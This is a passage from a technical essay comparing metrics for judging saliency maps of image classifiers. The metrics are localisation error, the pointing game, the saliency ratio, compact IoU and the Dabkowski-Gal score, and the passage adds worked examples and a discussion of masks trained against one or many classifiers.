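This score depends on both the quality of the map and the accuracy of the classifier. Zhou and colleagues' best network classified 65.0% of the validation photographs correctly on its first guess, so its official error could not fall below 35.0%. The error was 56.4%, so about two thirds of the correctly classified photographs also had a good enough box. The original GoogLeNet classified more photographs correctly (68.1%) but had a higher official error (60.1%). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its coarser maps, which have 7 by 7 cells instead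 of 14 by 14.

**The pointing game** uses only the map's highest pixel, so it needs no threshold or box from the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to measure how well a map singles out the requested class from everything else in the photograph. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the paper's basic map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. A contrastive version fixed this by subtracting the map for "not elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes what the two have in common.

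Fong and Vedaldi report both kinds of score for this contrastive method. It scored 51.0%, the best of all the methods, in their own pointing game on about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects. Its localisation error on ImageNet, which they took from Zhang and colleagues, was 57.0%, among the worst. The two tests use different datasets and also have different requirements. A map that keeps only the most distinctive parts can have its peak on the object and still yield a box that is far too small. The pointing game doesn't penalise such a map because it only requires the peak to fall on the object, and many compact maps get a nearly perfect score when the objects are central and annotated with boxes.

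**The continuous F1 score**, which Żołna and colleagues used, compares the unthresholded map with the annotated box. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it combines two quantities:

precision P = (saliency inside the box) / (saliency in the whole map)

recall R = (saliency inside the box) / (number of pixels in the box)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a photograph has several annotated boxes, the map's score is the highest F1 among them. Precision alone is the saliency ratio. Including recall penalizes a map for leaving parts of the box unmarked, sometimes severely. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the box around a dog has 30. A map that gives the 6 pixels of the dog's face a value of 1 and the rest 0 has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. A map that gives every pixel a value of 1 contains no information about where the dog is, but it scores higher, with a precision of 0.3, a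 recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46.

**Pixel average precision** uses object masks instead of boxes. Choe and colleagues define it by lowering the threshold in steps. At each threshold, precision is the share of the kept pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are kept. Both pool the pixels of all the test photographs. The score adds up the precision at each step, weighted by how much recall has grown since the last one:

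PxAP = Σ precision(τₗ) × (recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁))

Suppose four pixels belong to the object. The first threshold keeps two pixels, both on the object, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The second keeps four, three of them on the object, so precision and recall are both 0.75. The third keeps eight, including all four object pixels, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. The score is 1 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.81.

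This score doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a map still needs high values across the whole object to score well. On photographs from OpenImages, a dataset with object masks, Phang and colleagues measured 27.2% for a map with the same value everywhere. This is the baseline other maps should exceed, because a constant map's precision equals the share of pixels that belong to objects.

### The errors of 2017

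Dabkowski and Gal compare their masking model's localisation error with the errors of earlier methods, most of which they took from Fong and Vedaldi. All the saliency maps explain GoogLeNet's predictions. The comparison also includes two fixed boxes, which depend on neither the classifier nor the photograph.

| Source of the box | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| Masking model | 36.9 |
| Feedback | 38.7 |
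| Excitation backprop | 39.0 |
| Gradient | 41.7 |
| Guided backprop | 42.0 |
| Iterative mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | 43.1 |
| Central half of the image | 46.3 |
| CAM | 48.1 |
| LRP | 57.8 |
| Whole image | 59.7 |

LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

The masking model is clearly ahead, but the order of the next two methods is uncertain. Fong and Vedaldi report 38.8% for the feedback method, and excitation backprop reaches 38.7% under its best threshold rule.

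The error also depends on the classifier. When Dabkowski and Gal trained masking models for two other networks, the error was 36.7% for ResNet-50 and 39.8% for AlexNet. They suggest that AlexNet, the weakest of the three classifiers, needs more of the surroundings to recognise an object, which makes its masks less precise. If so, part of AlexNet's higher error comes from maps that correctly include the surroundings it relies on.

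### What a box in the centre achieves

The central rectangle beats CAM and LRP in this table. It also beats three methods that appear only in Fong and Vedaldi's comparison: Grad-CAM (47.5% at best), occlusion (48.6%) and contrastive excitation backprop (57.0%). Dabkowski and Gal attribute the rectangle's performance to the many ImageNet photographs that have one large, dominant object in the centre.

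The whole image has an IoU above 0.5 only if an annotated box covers more than half of it. It fails on 59.7% of photographs, so the other 40.3% must contain a box that big. The central rectangle, which covers half the image, passes over a wider range of box sizes. If the annotated box has the same centre and proportions, any size between 25% and 100% of the image gives an IoU above 0.5. For example, a box covering 30% of the image gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and one covering 80% gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

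CAM's maps may still be informative. Unlike the central rectangle, they can locate an object in a corner, but this rarely helps on ImageNet. On COCO, where objects are often small or off-centre, always pointing at the middle of the image succeeds only 27.9% of the time. Every method that Fong and Vedaldi tried did better, including the gradient method (36.4%) and Grad-CAM (41.1%). On difficult photographs, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present, the centre scored 17.9% and Grad-CAM 30.6%.

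Which fixed box does better depends on the set of ImageNet photographs. On the 50,000 training images that Phang and colleagues held out, the whole image had an error of 50.9% and the central rectangle 68.1%, the reverse of the 2017 order. Annotated boxes that fill the frame could cause this, because they match the whole image perfectly, but their IoU with Phang and colleagues' central rectangle, which covers 49.8% of the image, is 0.498, slightly too low to pass. A localisation error is therefore hard to interpret without the errors of fixed boxes on the same photographs.

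### Thresholds, tuning and progress since CAM

After 2016, researchers in weakly supervised localisation tried to make maps cover more of the object. CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive parts, so several groups hid or erased those parts during training to make the network learn from the rest. On the official metric, the best published accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

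Choe and colleagues argued in 2020 that this progress was illusory. Part of it came from differences in thresholds between papers, and part came from tuning. The newer methods have more settings than CAM, such as how much of the image to erase, and researchers chose these settings with the help of annotations. Some compared settings on the test images, and one group picked a threshold after looking at a few example results. Methods that are supposed to learn without boxes then benefit from them indirectly, and those with more settings can benefit more.

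Choe and colleagues also argued that methods of this kind need some annotations. They proved that a threshold can separate an object from its background only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background. In their duck example, suppose that 40% of image patches showing water come from duck pictures, but only 30% of patches showing webbed feet do, because geese and gulls have them too. Any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. They suggested that adding pictures of the background without the object could also solve this problem. Many pictures of water without ducks could lower the 40% to 10%, and a threshold of 20% would then keep the feet and exclude the water. Without such pictures, class labels alone can't show that the water isn't part of the duck.

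To fix this, they gave every method the same annotations. They divided each dataset into images with class labels for training, a small annotated set for tuning, and a test set used only for the final score. For ImageNet, the tuning set had ten photographs per class, on which they drew 18,532 boxes. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the tuning set. They then measured the share of test photographs with an IoU of at least 0.5, using the best threshold for each method. They supplied the class label, so classification errors didn't count.

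The study compared CAM with five later methods on three networks and three datasets. On ImageNet, CAM averaged 63.5%, and the best later method scored 0.3 points higher. A map that is simply brightest in the centre reached 52.5%. Across all three datasets, CAM averaged 63.8%, and the best later method scored 0.2 points higher. Several methods' published scores had looked better partly because the methods improved classification. In the extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, two of them raised classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average but located objects less well than CAM.

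Choe and colleagues then trained a simple network directly on the annotated images that the other methods had used only for tuning. It reached 66.3% on ImageNet and 92.0% on the birds, where CAM had 68.8%. With ten annotated images per class, training a network on them works better for finding objects than using them to tune a saliency map.

The extended version averages the box score over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the score depends less on any one threshold. It also draws a box around every connected region of the map and scores the best match, because the largest region isn't always the object. Under the revised protocol, all five later methods scored below CAM on average.

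It also applied pixel average precision to methods designed for explanation, on OpenImages. CAM scored 60.5%, integrated gradients 57.5% and the plain gradient 54.8%. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, scored 44.4%, below the 46.7% of a map that is brightest in the centre. The paper blurred these gradient maps heavily before scoring them, because stronger blurring had improved their scores on the tuning images. Blurring spreads saliency from scattered points over the pixels between them, which helps to fill in the object but adds no information about the classifier.

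After this critique, Bae and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, traced CAM's small regions to how the maps are computed and thresholded. One of their changes sets the threshold by a percentile of the map's values, so that a few extreme pixels matter less. They report the best results to that date on ImageNet, CUB and the OpenImages benchmark that Choe and colleagues had assembled. Phang and colleagues adopted pixel average precision but still reported localisation error and used it to select their best model.

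### The case for covering the object

Weakly supervised localisation aims to produce a map that covers the object. Using the same score to judge explanations assumes that the evidence a classifier uses fills the object and little else. A map that covers only part of the object, or something next to it, then counts as a worse explanation.

Simonyan and colleagues gave an early reason to expect saliency maps to match annotated boxes. Their maps mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. If the network has learned to recognise the object, these pixels should lie on it, and the box test checks whether they do.

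Zhou and colleagues argue that a network's design can make the assumption more accurate. In a network that averages each feature map, every location contributes to the class score, so training rewards the network for responding to all the distinctive parts of an object. If the network takes only the maximum, one strong part is enough. They trained GoogLeNet both ways. The two versions classified almost equally well, with errors of 35.0% for averaging and 35.6% for the maximum. As they predicted, the averaging version had a lower top-5 localisation error, though only slightly, at 43.0% against 45.3%.

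Żołna and colleagues argue that broad maps are useful in medical imaging, where a map should show every part of the scan that could influence the diagnosis, including parts that a particular classifier ignores. This is a reason to want a map of all the evidence in an image, but such a map no longer explains one classifier's decision.

Fong and Vedaldi included the localisation test only for completeness. Their deletion game looks for a minimal region or a misleading association, so they didn't expect its masks to match whole objects. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how an informative map can fail such a test. They trained a network on about 18,000 tags from web images and computed its map for "father" in a family photograph. The map concentrated mostly on the child, so they inferred that the network associates fathers with the presence of children. Scored against a box around the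 father, this map would count as an error.

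## A dog's face against the whole dog

A map can also score worse for covering more of the object than the classifier needs. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman raised this objection to the Dabkowski-Gal score in 2020, in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*. The score is based only on the classifier's decision, so a map covering an entire dog scores worse than one covering just the dog's face, because the face is enough to classify the image. They proposed scoring maps against the annotated box instead.

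### The objection in numbers

Take the dog on the grass again, whose bounding box covers 40% of the photograph and whose face covers 10%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier gives the right breed a probability of 0.95 on the whole-dog crop and 0.90 on the face crop. The Dabkowski-Gal scores are then

whole dog: log(0.40 / 0.95) = −0.865

face: log(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.197

Lower scores are better, and the face's score is lower by 1.332. Its crop is a quarter of the size of the whole dog's, which lowers the score by log 4, or 1.386, and its slightly lower probability raises the score by only 0.054.

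The face scores better than the whole dog as long as its probability is above 0.95 × 0.10 / 0.40, or about 0.24. Even a supporter of the smallest sufficient region should therefore accept part of the objection, because the formula can favour a face that isn't sufficient. Requiring a minimum probability of, say, 0.5 would fix this. It wouldn't satisfy Mokuwe and colleagues, who also object when the classifier recognises the dog from its face with 90% confidence. In that case the score works as Dabkowski and Gal intended.

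### What the saliency ratio measures

The proposed replacement is the saliency ratio, the saliency inside the box divided by the saliency in the whole map. A ratio of 1 means only that no saliency lies outside the box, though Mokuwe and colleagues describe it as perfect alignment with the box. A map of the face, a map of the whole dog, and a map that marks a single pixel on the dog's tail all score 1. The ratio removes the penalty for marking the body without adding a reward for it.

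The paper lists an intersection-over-union (IoU) metric among its contributions, but the formula contains no union. The denominator leaves out the unmarked part of the annotated box, which is where the face and the whole dog differ. The face's box has an IoU of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 with the annotated box and fails the usual test, while the whole dog's box has an IoU of 1. IoU would have reversed the order of the two maps, whereas the paper's ratio scores them equally.

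### The experiment of 2020

Mokuwe and colleagues used the ratio to test their own saliency method. Like Zeiler and Fergus, they cover a square of the image with grey and record how far the class probability falls. Trying eight sizes of square, from 50 to 150 pixels wide, at every position in a 224-by-224 image would take 401,408 runs of the classifier.

Their method takes 200 runs. After each run, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the fall for untried squares and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then chooses the next square by weighing the size of the predicted fall against the uncertainty, which is greater in unexplored parts of the picture. The Gaussian process's final predictions form the map.

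They made maps for 500 ImageNet photographs with VGG16 and compared six methods: their own, the exhaustive search, Fong and Vedaldi's masks, Grad-CAM, and two methods that trace the class score back through the network. They report that their method had higher ratios than Fong and Vedaldi's masks and the exhaustive search, which came last, and that it did about as well as the other three.

It is odd that the exhaustive search came last, because the new method approximates the same quantity from far fewer measurements. An example from Mokuwe and colleagues suggests a reason. In a photograph with the object in the middle, the exhaustive search put the saliency in the bottom right corner, which they count as a mistake. It may have been one, since a grey square can itself mislead a classifier. But if the classifier relied on something in that corner, the ratio penalised a correct map, as it would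 with a classifier that recognises cars by the road.

The experiment also leaves the original objection untested. On pictures of dogs, the new method mostly marked the head, and maps like that do well on the Dabkowski-Gal score. Mokuwe and colleagues didn't report that score for the six methods, so we don't know whether it would have ranked them differently.

### Five maps of one dog

An imagined photograph of 100 by 100 pixels allows a direct comparison of the scores. The dog's box is 80 pixels wide and 50 high, with 10 pixels to its left and right, 30 above it and 20 below. The dog covers 2,400 of the box's 4,000 pixels, and grass covers the other 1,600. The face fills a rectangle of 40 by 25 pixels in the upper left corner of the box.

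Each map gives its marked pixels a value of 1 and all others 0. The stray pixel lies in the bottom right corner of the photograph. The invented probabilities are 0.90 for the face crop and 0.95 for every crop that contains the whole dog.

| Marked region | Dabkowski-Gal score (lower is better) | Saliency ratio | IoU of the boxes | Pointing game | Continuous F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | −2.197 | 1 | 0.25 (fail) | hit | 0.40 |
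| Whole dog, by outline | −0.865 | 1 | 1 (pass) | hit | 0.75 |
| Filled bounding box | −0.865 | 1 | 1 (pass) | hit | 1 |
| Face and one stray pixel | −0.411 | 0.999 | 0.63 (pass) | hit | 0.40 |
| Whole image | 0.051 | 0.40 | 0.40 (fail) | hit | 0.57 |

The face has the best Dabkowski-Gal score of the five and the worst IoU. The stray pixel stretches the rectangle around the marked pixels to 90 by 70, or 63% of the image, which makes the Dabkowski-Gal score worse than the whole dog's. The larger rectangle also happens to contain the entire dog, which improves the IoU enough to turn a failed localisation into a success. Boxing only the largest connected region would undo both changes. The ratio barely changes, since the stray pixel holds only a thousandth of the saliency.

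None of these scores penalizes a map for marking the grass in the corners of the box. The outlined dog and the filled box have the same bounding rectangle, so their Dabkowski-Gal scores and IoUs are identical. The F1 score, which Żołna and colleagues compute against the box, rises from 0.75 to 1 when the map marks the grass as well. Scoring against an object mask would instead favor the outlined dog, which would get 1 on both IoU and F1, while the filled box would get 0.60 and 0.75.

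All five maps pass the pointing game because of how software handles ties. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), Quantus, a library of scores for explanations, counts a hit if any of the highest-valued pixels lies in the annotated region. On a map with the same value everywhere, every pixel ties for the highest value, so the map always scores a hit.

This rule helps methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which give every pixel in a patch the same value. *Playing the network backward* reports that picking one of the highest-valued pixels at random removes most of their advantage. For the five maps here, the chance of hitting the box this way equals the saliency ratio, so the map covering the whole image would hit it only 40% of the time.

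### The same formula under other names

Wang, Wang and colleagues had already published the ratio in *Score-CAM* (2019), as the energy-based pointing game. Their saliency method, also called Score-CAM, weights each feature map by how much the class score rises when the network is given only the parts of the photograph that the map highlights, so it doesn't need gradients.

They tested it with VGG16 on 500 ImageNet photographs, each with a single annotated box covering no more than half of the image. They excluded larger objects as unsuitable for measuring localisation. On a photograph that the object's box fills to 80%, even a map with the same value everywhere would score 0.80. These are the average ratios:

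| Method | Saliency inside the box (%) |
|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 63.7 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 44.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4 |
| Gradient | 41.3 |
| RISE | 36.3 |

Wang and colleagues take Score-CAM's lead as evidence that its maps contain less noise. RISE comes last, although it beat Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion when Petsiuk and colleagues tested them on a different network. The results may differ because the ratio depends on the map's lowest values as well as on the order of its pixels.

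Adding 0.1 to every pixel of the face map adds 1,000 to the total saliency, of which 400 falls inside the box, so the ratio drops from 1 to 1,400 / 2,000 = 0.70. The order of the pixels stays the same, and so do the pointing game, deletion and insertion results. RISE usually gives even background pixels a value above zero, because its values are averages of probabilities. Subtracting the map's minimum before scoring would remove such a constant, so a routine processing step can change the ranking of methods.

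Negative values cause a similar problem. An occlusion map is negative wherever covering that part of the photograph raises the class probability, as it did for the truck's bumper. Suppose the values inside the box are all positive and sum to 6, while those outside are all negative and sum to −2. The plain formula gives 6 / 4 = 1.5, although Mokuwe and colleagues state that the ratio lies between 0 and 1. Counting only positive values gives 1, and taking absolute values gives 6 / 8 = 0.75.

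Papers differ in how they treat negative values. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) counts only positive values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses Quantus but turns off the library's absolute-value step for its localisation scores.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call the formula relevance mass accuracy and use it with object masks. Their test images are computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about each scene, such as what material a tiny cyan sphere is made of. Each simple question is about one object, and the background contains no information about the answer, so saliency outside the mask is better evidence of a bad map than it would be in a photograph.

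Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it favours maps that cover an object's whole surface, when a classifier may rely on only part of it. Of their own two scores, relevance mass accuracy avoids this limitation but relevance rank accuracy does not, although they say both do. If the annotated region has K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest-valued pixels that lie in the region. A map therefore scores 1 only if it ranks every pixel of the object above every background pixel.

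In the imagined photograph, with the dog's box as the region, K is 4,000. The face map has only 1,000 nonzero pixels, so the other 3,000 have to come from the 9,000 pixels with a value of zero. If the software picks them at random, about 1,000 of them fall inside the box, so the rank accuracy is about 0.50. The outlined dog gets about 0.68 and the filled box gets 1. Unlike the ratio, rank accuracy therefore rewards a map for covering more of the box.

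Later work has given the formula more names. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses it with boxes under the name "energy game". Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, use it with masks and call it "saliency precision". They pair it with "saliency recall", which takes the brightest pixels that together hold 75% of the saliency and measures how much of the object they cover. Quantus includes the formula as "attribution localisation".

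Surveys differ on what a high ratio means. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) notes that recent studies often use the energy-based pointing game, and takes a higher value as a sign of higher fidelity. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that such scores do not measure fidelity to the model and can mislead when used alone. The warning is better founded, because a dog detector with no access to the classifier could get a perfect ratio.

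Even a faithful map may be too coarse to score well. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that a class activation map can't show detail finer than one cell of its feature map, so the number of cells a target occupies limits the map's precision. In a 7 by 7 map, each cell covers about 2% of the image. If a tumour covers 1% of the image and lies within one cell, a map that marks only that cell still has a ratio of about 0.5.

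Their remedy combines the usual coarse layer with finer ones. This raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. A small object may therefore get a low ratio because the map is coarse, even if the classifier uses nothing outside the object.

### Compact IoU

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies concept bottleneck models, which first score human-named concepts such as "horns" or "wheels" and then derive the class from those scores. Its variant of IoU, compact IoU, is meant to keep large saliency regions from inflating the result. It divides the overlap between the marked region and the object's mask by the area of the marked region alone. For a map with only ones and zeros, this is the saliency ratio.

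Compact IoU doesn't lower the score of an oversized map. If the marked region contains the whole object, that region is also the union in ordinary IoU, so both formulas give the same result. In the imagined photograph, the whole image scores 0.40 against the dog's box on both, while the face's score rises from 0.25 under ordinary IoU to 1 under compact IoU. Compact IoU therefore corrects for large maps only by raising the scores of small ones above theirs.

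Switching from ordinary IoU to compact IoU reversed a ranking in the paper's results. On concept maps for RIVAL10, a dataset with masks for objects and their parts, the new model scored lower than a rival called CSS on ordinary IoU (16.2% against 17.1%) but higher on compact IoU (44.6% against 39.3%). The new model's marked regions are apparently more precise but cover less of each concept, so whether this is an improvement depends on whether a reader needs precision or coverage.

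### Which map is right

If the question is which part of the photograph is enough to name the breed, the face is the better answer. Including the body quadruples the area and adds only 0.05 to the probability. The penalty on the whole-dog map is therefore appropriate for this question, though Mokuwe and colleagues treat it as a limitation.

The whole dog may be the better answer if we want to know what the classifier uses. The two crops can't settle this, because both show the face. Suppose we cover the face but leave the body visible. If the probability of the breed falls to 0.05, the body is of little use by itself, and the face map has captured most of the evidence. If the probability stays at 0.85, the body is also sufficient, and the face map has left out half of the explanation. The Dabkowski-Gal scores are the same in both cases.

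Moayeri and colleagues ran a related test on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes such as "dog" and "truck". They greyed out one annotated part at a time, such as the ears, tail or wheels. For most combinations of part and classifier, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The largest average fall, for one family of networks, was about 3.5 points. No single part was necessary, which suggests that these classifiers could use other evidence.

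That supports larger maps, but the remaining evidence could have been in the background as well as in the rest of the object. Telling a dog from a truck is also much easier than telling a Scottish terrier from a standard schnauzer, so parts that are unnecessary for identifying a broad class may be essential for identifying a breed.

The answer can also differ between networks. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) finds that one network focuses more on an animal's face than BVLC CaffeNet does, and has a much sparser map. If both maps are faithful, the smaller map is right for the first network and the larger one is right for CaffeNet. As long as both maps stay inside the box, the saliency ratio would be 1 for each, even if the maps were swapped between the networks.

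The same paper divides the relevance outside the box by the relevance inside it to measure how much context matters to the classifier. For classes such as "airplane" and "sheep", most of the relevance lay inside the box, and the paper concludes that context mattered little to the network. This reading assumes that the map is faithful, so it can't also be used to test the map.

Moayeri and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. They added noise to either the object or the background and compared the accuracies, a_o with a noisy object and a_b with a noisy background:

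relative foreground sensitivity = (a_b − a_o) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here ā is the average of the two accuracies. If accuracy is 0.8 with a noisy background and 0.6 with a noisy object, the sensitivity is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. A higher value means the classifier depends more on the object.

Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images had the lowest values, yet their Grad-CAM maps matched the objects well. Across all the networks, five measures of agreement with the object's mask, including the saliency ratio, did not separate the models strongly or consistently. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that a classifier depends on the object.

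A reader may also want the object itself, for example to cut the dog out of the picture. The whole-dog map is then right, whatever the classifier needed. The saliency ratio is the wrong score for this purpose because a single pixel can satisfy it, and IoU or F1 against an object mask would be better.

The ratio has a clearer role when the aim is to change the classifier. Rao and colleagues train classifiers to put their saliency inside annotated boxes so that, for example, a network stops treating a person in the picture as evidence for "bicycle". Here, saliency outside the box is a fault by definition, because the trainer has decided what the classifier should use. Rao and colleagues add the negative of the ratio to the training objective and compare this penalty with an older one, the average difference between the map and a box filled with ones.

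For the imagined photograph, the older penalty is 0.30 for the face, 0.16 for the outlined dog and 0 for the filled box, so training pushes the network to mark the grass in the box's corners too. The ratio is 1 for all three, so the network can use any part of the box. On two collections of everyday photographs, Rao and colleagues found that networks trained with the ratio focused on the objects, although the boxes also contained background.

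## Masks trained for one classifier or for many

One classifier may recognise a dog's breed from its face, while another may also use the body. Żołna and colleagues (2018, final version 2020) wanted masks that mark every part of a photograph that any classifier could use. In 2020 Phang and colleagues compared such masks with masks made for a single classifier. In their main comparison, the masks for many classifiers had a lower localisation error, meaning they matched the annotated boxes better, but a worse Dabkowski-Gal score.

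### An image made of two identical halves

Żołna and colleagues explain their idea with an imaginary dataset in which every image consists of two copies of a smaller picture, side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another uses only the right, and they are equally accurate because the copies contain the same information. A mask of everything the classifier uses covers the left half for the first and the right half for the second. A mask that works for both classifiers has to cover the whole image.

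Earlier methods look for the masking network m with the highest score S(m, f) against one given classifier f. Żołna and colleagues look for the m with the highest average score over all possible classifiers:

E_f [S(m, f)]

This average gives more weight to classifiers that still do well on the masked images. Each classifier's weight is proportional to exp(−L), where L is its classification loss on those images. If one classifier's loss is 1 higher than another's, it gets about 37% of the other's weight.

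Nobody can compute an average over all possible networks. Żołna and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier and a masking network in turn:

1. Start with a ResNet-50 that can already classify ImageNet photographs.
2. Train the classifier for one step, on intact photographs and on the same photographs with the marked region removed.
3. Pick a classifier from a pool of saved copies. Half the time this is the newest copy, and otherwise it is an older one.
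4. Train the masking network for one step, so that removing the region it marks leaves the chosen classifier less certain.
5. Repeat, saving a copy of the classifier every 100 steps and deleting one at random whenever the pool reaches 30.

With the doubled images, the masking network might first cover the left half. The classifier would then learn to use the right half, and the mask would have to grow to cover both halves, because older copies of the classifier in the pool still depend on the left.

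### Uncertainty instead of a wrong answer

Żołna and colleagues found that rewarding the masking network when the classifier gets the answer wrong led to misleading patterns. A mask could succeed by changing the answer from one dog breed to another, with most of the dog still visible.

They therefore reward entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The masking network maximises

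(entropy of the output after removal) − λ × (size of the mask)

where λ sets the price of marking more pixels. Suppose a mask changes the output for a Scottish terrier to 1% "Scottish terrier" and 99% "standard schnauzer". The classification loss is −log(0.01), or 4.6, so a network rewarded for wrong answers has done well. The entropy is only 0.06, while the maximum for 1000 classes is log(1000), or 6.9. To get close to the maximum, the mask has to remove the evidence for every breed.

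The size of the masks depends on λ as well as on the evidence. Żołna and colleagues chose λ for each experiment so that the masks marked about 50% of the pixels. With a higher λ, the same procedure would have produced smaller maps of what "any classifier" could use.

### Boxes and filled-in holes

On ImageNet's validation set, masks from a network trained against many classifiers had a localisation error of 36.1%, and the error stayed between 36.0% and 36.3% over ten training runs. The same network trained against one fixed classifier had an error of 53.5%, worse than the 46.3% that Dabkowski and Gal report for a rectangle in the centre of the image. Dabkowski and Gal's own masking model had an error of 36.7%, and a system trained on annotated boxes had an error of 34.3%.

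λ was set to give both versions masks of about the same average size, so the gap of 17.4 points is not evidence that larger masks match boxes better. The fixed-classifier masks were much more fragmented. Their total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, was 7,000, compared with 2,500 for the many-classifier masks. Fragmented masks produce poor boxes because the box surrounds only the largest connected part.

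Despite the gap, a mask trained for one classifier can find objects almost as well as one trained for many. Dabkowski and Gal also trained against a fixed classifier, and came within 0.6 points of the many-classifier result by penalising rough masks and varying what replaced the hidden pixels. Żołna and colleagues think these measures treat the symptoms of relying on one classifier. Their own method needs no smoothness penalty and, unlike Dabkowski and Gal's model, isn't given the photograph's true class.

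Most of the improvement came from continuing to train the classifier. When Żołna and colleagues kept only the newest copy of the classifier, the error was 36.5%, so the pool of older copies lowered it by just 0.4 percentage points. The masking network's design mattered more. The best version shares its first layers with the classifier, and giving it separate first layers raised the error to 46.8%.

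They also tested whether the masks had removed the evidence. They cut the marked region out of each photograph and used inpainting software to fill the hole from the surrounding pixels. They then ran the inpainted photographs through 37 classifiers, including 20 newly trained copies of ResNet-50.

Most of these classifiers failed on photographs where the holes from the fixed-classifier masks were left unfilled, which made the masks look effective. Accuracy rose dramatically after inpainting, because enough of the object remained around the holes for the software to restore it. The shape of the holes had probably caused much of the earlier failure. Inpainting didn't raise accuracy with the many-classifier masks. Shape may explain part of this difference too, because software can fill many small holes more easily than one large one.

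Another experiment suggests that the masking network learns to find objects in general. Żołna and colleagues trained a version on photographs from only half of ImageNet's classes. Its localisation error was between 39.5% and 43.1% on four groups of classes that were not used to train either the classifier or the masking network, compared with 39.5% and 38.7% on the two groups used in training. This ability is useful for finding unfamiliar objects, but a network that can mark an object without identifying its class may reveal little about why a classifier chose one class over another.

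### Two scores from the same rectangle

Phang and colleagues trained some masking networks against a fixed ResNet-50 and others against a pool of changing classifiers. The training objective gave two requirements equal weight. The classifier had to recognise the photograph from the marked region alone, and had to be as uncertain as possible when that region was missing.

They used the same rectangle for both scores, drawn around the largest connected region with above-average mask values. A difference in how the scores turn maps into boxes therefore can't explain a disagreement between them. These are the results on the 50,000 photographs that they held out from the training set:

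| Region | Average mask value (% of image) | Localisation error (%) | Dabkowski-Gal score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for one fixed classifier | 35.5 | 35.7 | 0.07 |
| Mask for many classifiers | 47.1 | 33.4 | 0.13 |
| Central half | 49.8 | 68.1 | −0.09 |
| Whole image | 100 | 50.9 | 0.44 |

The many-classifier masks are a third larger than the single-classifier masks. Their boxes pass the IoU test on 2.3% more of the photographs, but their Dabkowski-Gal score is worse by 0.06, which means the typical ratio of area to probability is about 6% higher.

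The central rectangle has the worst localisation error of the four and the best Dabkowski-Gal score. It also beats all 26 trained versions in Phang and colleagues' main table, the best of which scored −0.03. It scores well only because of its area, since the typical class probability is lower on this crop (0.54) than on whole images (0.64).

The trade-off between the two scores appears in six of the table's ten pairs of masking networks. The networks in each pair were trained with a two-part objective and differ only in whether the classifier was fixed. In those six pairs, the many-classifier masks had lower localisation error but a worse Dabkowski-Gal score. In a seventh, they had lower error and the same score. The other three pairs don't fit the pattern. For example, when the masking networks could use only the classifier's first group of layers, the fixed-classifier version was better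 on both scores.

A change to the training that keeps the same choice of classifiers gives better evidence that mask size affects the scores. Phang and colleagues retrained the versions that use the classifier's last two groups of layers, filling the hidden parts of each photograph with DFNet, a network that paints plausible content into holes. The many-classifier masks shrank from 46.4% of the image to 32.3%. Their localisation error rose from 33.2% to 38.7%, while their Dabkowski-Gal score improved from 0.11 to 0.01. The fixed-classifier masks changed in the same direction on all three measures.

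The average mask value is only a rough guide to the size of the box, though. One fixed-classifier version, trained only to preserve the class, had an average mask value of 11.2%. Its boxes still passed the IoU test on 60.2% of the photographs, so they must usually have been much larger than the marked area inside them. Its Dabkowski-Gal score was 0.14, slightly worse than the many-classifier masks' score in the table above.

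Phang and colleagues trained a final version of each kind and tested both on ImageNet's official validation set, where the trade-off disappeared. The many-classifier masks did better on both scores, with an error of 35.8% against 39.7% and a Dabkowski-Gal score of 0.52 against 0.59. They were still larger, covering 44.6% of the image against 37.1%. The extra area may have made the crops easier to recognise, by enough to offset the penalty for size.

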